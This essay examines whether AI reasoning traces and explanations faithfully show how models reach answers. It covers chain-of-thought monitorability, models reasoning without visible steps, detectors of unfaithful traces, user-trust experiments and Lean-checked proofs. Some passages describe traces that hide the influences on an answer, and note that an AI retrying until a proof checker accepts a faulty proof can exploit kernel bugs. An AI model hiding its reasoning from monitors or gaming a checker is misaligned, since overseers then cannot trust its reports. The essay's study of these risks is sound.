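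Detection may be harder in medicine. If a model can't solve a mathematics problem, its trace contains no real solution, so a correct answer looks suspicious. But a model can write a plausible case for sarcoidosis whether or not a letter or a label prompted it, so the trace might contain no sign that a detector could use.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, also found that traces are generally but not perfectly informative, and that longer traces are usually more informative. Chen and colleagues had found that traces that omitted a hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Both findings can be true, because a long trace gives an observer more information even if it leaves out one influence.

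*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why traces should be most informative on hard problems. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they generate. Each layer can build only on the results of earlier layers, so a model that writes nothing can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can feed that result back into the first layer and continue the calculation. Any long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text. People may still be unable to understand that text, because the model may not use words with their ordinary meanings.

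The argument applies only to tasks that need many successive steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of 20 benchmarks in which writing a trace helped a great deal with mathematics and symbolic logic and far less with other tasks. Traces often make little difference on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that supplied 300 of the 498 questions in Young's studies. This may partly explain why those studies found more omissions than METR did. Recognizing a typical case of sarcoidosis is probably more like answering a knowledge question than doing a long calculation. If the model can recognize it immediately, the doctor has no structural reason to expect the trace to show how.

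Designers can also force an answer to depend on the written steps. For example, a language model can translate a question into a short program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The program faithfully records the calculation, and people can check it as an argument, but it does not show why the model wrote that program. Wang regards such arrangements as exceptions and argues that researchers should otherwise assume that reasoning takes place mainly in a model's internal states and that the written steps give only a partial view of it.

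### Reasoning without visible steps

Models are also getting better at solving hard problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this trend, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the earlier models the institute tested could solve only problems that would take about six. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, so it will probably keep growing.

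This weakens the case for relying on traces, because METR's best result concerned clues that models from 2025 could not use without writing out the steps. A newer model may be able to use many of the same clues without doing so. Its trace would then not need to contain the steps, though it might still contain enough for a detector like o3.

Some researchers are therefore trying to translate a model's internal activity into text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, work out which words the activity at each layer inclines the model to write. They then train a classifier to recognize the patterns that accompany unfaithful traces. Across five sets of questions and two models, the classifier scored about 74%, where guessing would score 50%. A language model that judged one of the two models' traces from their text alone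 averaged 57.5%.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that this kind of translation was proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation programs applies here too, since a doctor who relied on a translation would need evidence that it was accurate. That evidence is hard to collect. For example, Wang and colleagues needed traces already labeled faithful or unfaithful to score their classifier, and those labels depend on the same disputed definitions.

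### People who misreport their reasons

A common reply is that people misreport their reasons too, and we trust them anyway. The classic evidence is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. One of its experiments works like a hint test for people. Shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had any effect when the experimenters asked about it.

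Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly have caused it, without observing what did. People who had only heard about a situation tended to give the same reasons as the people in it. Hatherley and colleagues see no clear reason to hold post-hoc explanations of AI outputs to a higher standard than human experts' explanations. They argue that doctors rely on experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments, and may be biased or promote overconfidence.

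A diagnostic system with a good record on similar patients can deserve the same trust as an experienced doctor, even if its reasoning trace doesn't accurately report how it reached the diagnosis. Patients who trust a doctor rely on her training and record, not on her ability to observe her own mind, and a second doctor can check whether the findings support the diagnosis.

The reply is much weaker if the explanation is meant to reveal hidden influences, because people do not trust one another's reports for that purpose either. In many drug trials, the doctors who assess the patients do not know who received the drug. A doctor who knew might expect improvement, see it where there was none, and sincerely deny that her expectations had affected her. Researchers therefore withhold the information rather than rely on her to explain her assessments. Similarly, a hospital that worries about labels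 on scans should crop them out before the system processes the scans, whatever the system's explanations contain.

The comparison is also incomplete because a network's mistakes can be so unfamiliar. People know from long experience how expectations, friendship and tiredness distort human judgment, so they know roughly what to guard against. Few would think to guard against a diagnosis that depends on a label, or a recommendation of palliative care that depends on badminton. A system's quirks may also affect patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's affect only her own patients.

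However, it is easier to find out what influenced a model than what influenced a person. A shopper who has picked a pair of stockings cannot choose again as if for the first time. But the doctor can test the influence of the referral letter much as she could test the effect of asthma on the pneumonia model, by changing the record and running the system again (several times, if its outputs vary). This works even if no trace mentions the letter. She does have to think of the letter first, and an explanation can help her think of what to remove.

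## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

An explanation may help a doctor notice that a diagnosis is wrong, or it may only make her more confident in whatever diagnosis she reads. Researchers can test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and recording which ones they accept. If a doctor accepts 90% of the right diagnoses and only 45% of the wrong ones, her acceptance is some evidence that a diagnosis is right. It would be no evidence if she also accepted 90% of the wrong ones, however carefully she read the explanations.

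The likelihood ratio is the rate at which readers accept right answers divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. It is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after a reader accepts it. If a system is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1, and a ratio of 2 raises them to 38 to 1, or about 97%. For rejections, the calculation uses rejection rates instead. The second doctor rejects 10% of right diagnoses and 55% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.18, so her rejection lowers the odds from 19 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, or 78%.

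An explanation gives its reader evidence only if it helps her tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the text contains evidence that a better reader would have used. The ratio of right to wrong answers among those she accepts can rise simply because she has become stricter and accepts only the answers she feels surest about, so we also have to check how many right answers she accepts.

### An experiment with exam problems

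Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this kind of test on high school graduates, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They wanted readers who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Everyone earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

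The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. A second model wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments after the first model had answered. The table gives the rates at which people accepted answers as correct, the likelihood ratios calculated from those rates, and false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

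| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 40.9% |

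(Another of their tables has slightly different figures, which give 1.14 for the answer alone and 1.38 for the trace.)

All these ratios are low. Even the highest is about the same as that of the imagined radiologist who endorsed every correct output and 70% of the wrong ones. False trust looks alarming mainly because the researchers made half the answers wrong, so accepting answers at random would have produced a false trust of 50%. They chose this proportion because a nearly perfect system would have made every condition look good.

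If people responded the same way to a system that was right 95% of the time, false trust would be 4.5% with the answer alone and 3.7% with a trace. Answers that trace readers rejected would still be right 91% of the time. These readers would do better to accept every answer, but to do that they need to know the system's record, which no trace contains. An expert reader might be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

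### Persuading and informing

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. The share of correct judgments rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against. A rejection also became a better sign that an answer was wrong. People rejected 40% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones with the answer alone, and 25% and 46% with a trace. These results don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because people who read them accept more answers, right or wrong.

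Two of their other claims conflict with their own figures. They write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but false trust was highest with no explanation, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They also write that only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but summaries did both too, by smaller amounts.

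The one-sided explanation comes closest to persuading people without informing them, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. But it raised acceptance of right answers by more. People can accept more answers of both kinds while getting better at telling them apart, getting worse, or staying the same.

The experiment is too small to settle much. If the roughly 200 judgments in each condition are treated as independent, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.42 for the answer alone and from 1.12 to 1.72 for traces. The researchers' significance tests compare each condition with the arguments for and against, so none compares traces with the answer alone. A rough calculation from their figures gives a difference in accuracy between those two of 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 17.

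Their tests found no significant difference in accuracy or in acceptance of wrong answers between traces and arguments for and against. People were less accurate with the answer alone than with arguments for and against (p = 0.032), and their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). However, a simpler comparison in the same appendix estimates that arguments for and against raised accuracy by 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

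People who said they could not solve a problem at all most resemble someone relying on an opaque system. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly when shown only the answer, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with a trace. These subgroups are even smaller, but their results don't suggest that traces are especially dangerous for people who cannot check the answer.

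Showing people arguments for and against an answer is still a sensible precaution, for instance in Alice's choice about chemotherapy, but it is less clear why it would work. Palod and colleagues print an example in which the answer to a calculus problem is right and the case against it lists mistakes someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong. The solution contains none of these mistakes, and the same objections would apply to almost any answer. Perhaps readers notice when the best available objection is weak, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

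### Questions that most people get wrong

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2021, with older kinds of AI systems and explanations. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. With the system's help, people who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the system's confidence.

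*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on yes-or-no and either-or questions about surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Participants read responses from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

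Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The likelihood ratio was 0.86 without an explanation and 0.94 with one. A ratio below 1 means that an answer was less likely to be right if a reader accepted it than if the reader rejected it. This is less surprising given that the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers seem more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made the readers' judgment of whether Theta was right only slightly less misleading.

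Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, that fell to 28%, and their average confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. In a hospital, this could matter more than the change in acceptance, since people often discover that a diagnosis is wrong by asking a follow-up question.

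This kind of persuasion does harm when the system is unreliable, but it can help when the system is usually right. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had responded in the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from 65% to 75%, because nearly all the additional answers they accepted would have been true. But people who accepted every answer would have reached 95%. A persuasive explanation can therefore make people's beliefs more accurate by getting them to defer, without giving them evidence that they should.

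Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured readers' confidence in an answer instead of whether they accepted it. They showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a reader gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and readers scored 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model.

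The models' own confidence, measured by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored much higher, between 0.75 and 0.78. Each system therefore contained useful evidence about which of its answers were right, but its explanations conveyed little of it. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of how confident the model was. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' ratings were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is what one would expect, but the researchers selected these cases after the experiment, so nobody had yet used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

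A brief, accurate statement of how likely an answer is to be right may help a reader more than a page of reasons she can't assess, as a computational reliabilist would hope. If testing has shown that a system's diagnoses are often wrong when they are labeled "I am not sure," a doctor who sees that label has a good reason to order another test, even though the label doesn't explain how the system reached its diagnosis. The label is useful only if someone has checked it against the correct answers, as AlphaFold 3's designers did with its accuracy scores.

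### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

Readers who can't judge an answer might still notice bad reasoning for it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one explanation each and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Each explanation argued that someone's action in a pictured situation was or was not morally acceptable. The researchers had started with sound explanations and put mistakes into most of them by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or the description.

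People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with contradictions, 66.3% of those with invented details, 39.4% of those with omissions and 15.5% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio for a report of an error is therefore about 4.5 for contradictions, 4.3 for invented details and 2.5 for omissions. These ratios are far better than those for accepting answers to exam problems. However, the researchers asked people directly whether there was an error, a question doctors usually don't see on their screens. Bad reasoning can also lead to a right answer.

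Omissions are also the most common mistake in practice. Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models and had one of the six, GPT-5.2, classify the errors. Omissions appeared in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some may have been harmless, since people leave out steps too obvious to mention. But readers who missed a mistake of any kind trusted the system about as much as if the explanation had been sound.

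The omissions in this study were missing steps in an argument, which a careful reader can in principle find by checking whether the conclusion follows. A hidden influence, such as the clinic's label on a scan, leaves no gap in the argument, so a doctor reading the explanation is even less likely to discover it than these readers were to find a missing step.

Whether people agreed with the verdict affected how often they reported errors in the explanation. Each scenario was labeled with the verdict most annotators preferred. People reported errors in 4% of the sound explanations when the system's verdict matched the label and in 27% when it did not. The second rate is close to the 31% rate at which they reported a real omission in an explanation for the preferred verdict. Someone who dislikes a conclusion probably looks harder for a mistake or treats the conclusion itself as one. A doctor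 who already suspects sarcoidosis may therefore read an explanation for that diagnosis too generously.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "might". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, and the researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. Confident wording did make people less willing to report errors, but these averages must include sound explanations, because they are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of mistake. If confident wording also reduced false alarms on sound explanations, readers may have become more lenient without becoming worse at telling good reasoning from bad. We would need separate rates for sound and flawed explanations in each tone to find out.

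### The feeling of understanding

Explanations often leave people feeling that they understand, but this feeling can be misleading. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and sewing machines, and then to write out step by step how some of them work. People lowered their ratings after trying, and Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller, or absent, for national capitals, the plots of films and procedures such as baking, so people are not equally overconfident about everything they know.

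One reason they suggested is that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake what they see for what they know. An explanation on a screen could have the same effect. A doctor reading about enlarged nodes and calcium levels has every step in front of her, so she may not notice that she could not reproduce the argument or say what would have counted against it. This goes beyond their result, since they did not study people reading explanations from machines.

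The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in the same year that the sense of understanding is no sign that an explanation is true. Trout traced the feeling partly to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable after learning what it was. False theories can produce the feeling as easily as true ones. A physician who believed that an imbalance of four bodily fluids caused illness could explain almost any symptom, and presumably felt that he understood his patients.

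Trout's argument shows that the feeling of understanding does not guarantee truth, but it could still be weak evidence. A mechanic who feels she understands why an engine is stalling may usually be right, because for years she has found out within the hour whether such feelings were correct. We can test whether the feeling is evidence by calculating the likelihood ratio for the feeling instead of for acceptance.

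After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked readers whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. According to counts recovered from the published percentages, with one-sided explanations readers said yes for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones, a ratio of 1.02. With summaries, they said yes for 66 and 62. The feeling of understanding was thus almost useless as a sign that the answer was right. Kim and colleagues found much the same when they asked people to rate how well Theta had justified its answers. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

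Traces did a little better, with readers saying they had helped on 62 right answers and 51 wrong ones. But readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they said the trace had *not* helped. They then accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, so their acceptance rate was 2.3 times as high for right answers. When they said the trace had helped, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, and the rate was only 1.05 times as high. A trace that rambles or keeps changing direction may be a sign that the problem was hard for the model, and a polished explanation written afterwards would remove that sign. However, the numbers are small, and readers were asked whether the trace had helped after they judged the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

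A trace that is easier to understand doesn't necessarily help people catch mistakes. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned long traces into diagrams that readers can open step by step, and tested them on 18 people. With the diagrams, people summarized the model's strategy better and found the work less demanding, and several said they felt more confident. But 17 of the 18 judged the answer correctly with the plain text, and 16 or 17 did so with the diagrams. The problems were too easy to show whether the diagrams would help people spot a wrong answer to a hard problem.

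Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied these ideas to science in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They worry that scientists who rely on AI tools will think they understand phenomena better than they do. They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis but consider only those that suit the tools. Under an illusion of objectivity, scientists forget that a tool reflects its makers' choices and its training data. These illusions could lead scientists to produce more research but understand less of what they study.

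Their article bases its warning on research in psychology and other fields, not on an experiment with scientists who use AI. The warning is also consistent with the central claim of computational reliabilism. A biologist can be justified in believing a predicted protein structure that she doesn't understand. Her mistake would be to think she understands it, because she may then stop looking for an explanation or trust the system on a protein unlike any it was tested on. Explanations that give her a false sense of understanding make this mistake more likely, so a bare answer with an honestly reported accuracy figure would sometimes be safer.

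### When checking is easier than solving

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments mostly gave people explanations they could not check. Suppose a program outputs that 8,051 is not a prime number. A reader with pencil and paper may need a while to verify this. If the program also outputs that 8,051 = 83 × 97, she can do the multiplication in a minute. She will accept nearly all correct factorizations and almost no incorrect ones, so the likelihood ratio might be 100 or more. She does not need to know whether the program is reliable or how it found the factors.

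Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations rarely help people do better than the AI system alone, and help only to the extent that they let people verify its answer. The exam problems fit this account, because checking a page of calculus requires knowing whether each step is legitimate, which takes almost as much skill as solving the problem. To isolate the effect of the explanation, Palod and colleagues chose people without that skill, so their results can't show what explanations do for readers who can check them.

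Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2023, in five studies with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI system. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation that was easy to check. This benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it, so overreliance is not inevitable.

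Kim and colleagues found signs of the same thing. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. So an easy check helped, but most people still accepted an answer that simple arithmetic would have refuted. The three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

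When answers came without an explanation, adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, so the likelihood ratio rose from 0.86 to 1.08. Most people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who did gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, although people who open links may already be more careful. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and a list of irrelevant or invented sources could make a wrong answer look more credible.

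Explanations help most when readers can check them completely, but those readers no longer have to defer to the system. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, recommend that researchers put less effort into explaining opaque systems after the fact and more into having qualified experts verify the systems' outputs. Users who can't check an answer themselves would still have to rely on tests and track records, which are also what computational reliabilism depends on.

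Medical explanations usually allow only a partial check. A doctor can quickly confirm the findings an explanation lists, but she would have to read the whole record to confirm that it left nothing out. A designer could make this easier by having the system list the findings that would count against sarcoidosis, such as a positive culture for tuberculosis or past work with beryllium, and where in the record each would appear. The doctor could then look for them herself and ask the patient about any the record does not cover.

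## Proofs that are checked by computer but not understood

A reader can confirm the factorization herself by multiplying 83 by 97, but some mathematical proofs are so long that only a computer can check every step. Someone who accepts such a proof defers to a machine, as the doctor does, and may have no idea why the theorem is true.

### The four-color theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while coloring a map of the counties of England, that four colors were enough to keep neighboring counties different. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* recounts how long it took to prove that four are enough for every flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They showed that if any maps needed five colors, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of countries. A computer then ran for over a month to show that that map could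 contain none of them, so no map needs five colors.

A proof is surveyable if a person can check every step, and nobody could do that with the computer proof of the four-color theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had until then counted only surveyable arguments as proofs, so accepting this one changed the concept of proof. As Duede and Davey (2024) explain his reasoning in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, anyone who believes the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths. This premise is about equipment, like the claim that a thermometer is accurate, and only experience can support it. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem, but only in the way they know the result of an experiment.

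Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may use a lemma that she remembers proving that morning. She does not test her memory first, and its reliability is not a premise of her proof. Burge thinks she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it. A review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding* explains that an entitlement is a warrant that a person can have without being able to cite reasons.

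Burge thought the same of Appel and Haken's program, because it did what they would have done by hand and they knew what it was doing at every stage. He contrasted it with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she had always been right before, people would have good inductive grounds for believing her, but they would lack the kind of warrant that a proof gives. Duede and Davey agree, and they put neural networks in the same position as the genius. (They describe the computer's task in 1977 as coloring the 1,834 arrangements, which is a simplification, but their argument does not depend on it.)

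Tymoczko and Burge thus disagreed about what kind of knowledge the computer provided, but neither thought that a person must survey the proof before believing the theorem.

### How a proof checker works

Appel and Haken wrote a program for one problem, whereas a proof assistant is a program that can check proofs on any subject if they are written in its formal language. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

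Lean breaks a proof into small steps, and a program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. Suppose earlier steps have established that 6 is even and that the square of every even number is even. If the next step is that 36 is even, the kernel confirms that a rule allows it. The kernel would reject the proof if that step were instead that 36 is odd, or if no earlier step had established that 6 is even.

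The kernel ignores who or what wrote a proof, so an unreliable source can still be useful. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 supposed proofs and only ten are correct. Nobody could justifiably believe a theorem just because this system had announced it. But if a checker accepts all the correct proofs and only one in a million of the faulty ones, about 99.99% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. The checker's likelihood ratio is a million, compared with at best 1.44 for the people who judged answers to exam problems.

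Duede and Davey conclude that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque system's proof even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. The knowledge comes from the checker, and people understand how it works. For a computational reliabilist, too, the reliable process that matters here is the checker rather than the AI system.

### What people still have to check

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the one they care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

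That mistake is harmless, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, and so is a gap between what a paper announces and what its code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

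Definitions need checking too. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that the system proved it. This evidence is good but not conclusive, since a wrong definition would only probably have made the statement false.

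The axioms are easier to check. Lean has three standard ones, but users can add more, and someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reader can see any that were added.

Finally, the checker may be faulty. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a user's false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a programming mistake, which Lean's developers corrected soon after learning of it. A second, independent checker also accepted the disproof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), by the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, compares such checkers to a spare car that someone tows everywhere but that won't start when the first one breaks down. De Moura points out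 that the second checker was out of date and failed because of an unrelated mistake, already fixed in its current version.

The episode shows that a proof's source can matter. If faulty proofs contained only random mistakes, hardly any would exploit a fault in the kernel. An AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something is much more likely to find such a fault, so nobody can assume an error rate of one in a million for its proofs. The episode also weakens Burge's comparison with memory. The entitlement Burge describes lasts only until there is a reason for doubt, and mathematicians have had one since July. They now need evidence that their checkers work, which is closer to Tymoczko's picture of well-tested equipment.

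*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it does not rule out faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron, a version written in another programming language, reduces that risk. These checkers are not entirely independent of what they check, because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

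Durán and Formanek could not say where such a chain of reasons ends. For a computer-checked proof, it ends with the assumptions that set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians already accept, and that computers are working normally.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A zero is an input for which the function's output is zero, and the zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern.

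On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

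The statement was easier to check than the proof. Mathlib already contained it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in print, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the proof. They ran on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not interfere.

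*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and both the official kernel and an independent one accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran this check with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Claude. Using Claude Code would be a worry if this were the only check, but Rubinstein published the scripts for others to repeat, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others ran their own checks.

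On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It also passed, this time with six kernels. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need almost 24 years to read the original and just over five weeks to read the short version. The proof may therefore become surveyable, although nobody could follow such difficult mathematics at that speed.

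### How far mathematicians understand the proof

Alpöge supplied the starting idea, adapted from an argument Sergei Stepanov had used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. But Claude supplied much of the technical machinery, and Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered it. He had also generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but considered it unreadable and did not publish it. A few days after the release, Buzzard commented that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

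Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft, dated November 22, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of these outright, so the reader still has to rely on the Lean code for them. Other mathematicians are working on the proof too, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a lecture about it in Cambridge on December 1.

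Specialists understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before a computer confirmed it, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis the confirmation came first. In September an Anthropic model produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that this proof followed a 1995 exposition of an argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor.

The certainty of the formal proof does not carry over to a guide written afterwards. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get something that Lean accepts. It argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If this is right, the Lean code can justify belief in the theorem, but someone who studies the written proof learns an argument that no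 computer has checked. Likewise, a mathematician could read a persuasive but wrong account of the Riemann proof and feel that she understood the proof.

### What each side can claim

By November 21, a number theorist who had read the communities' statement was justified in believing the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody could yet fully explain to her why it is true. For reliabilists, this is a very clear case of justification without understanding. It is a counterexample to the strong demand that a person must grasp the reasons for a particular answer before she may believe it.

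Internalists can reply that this number theorist had plenty of reasons. She understood the hypothesis, could explain why a proof that passes a sound checker must be correct, and knew which checks people had run. She therefore met the modest demand, and her reasons were far better than those a doctor gets from a test report.

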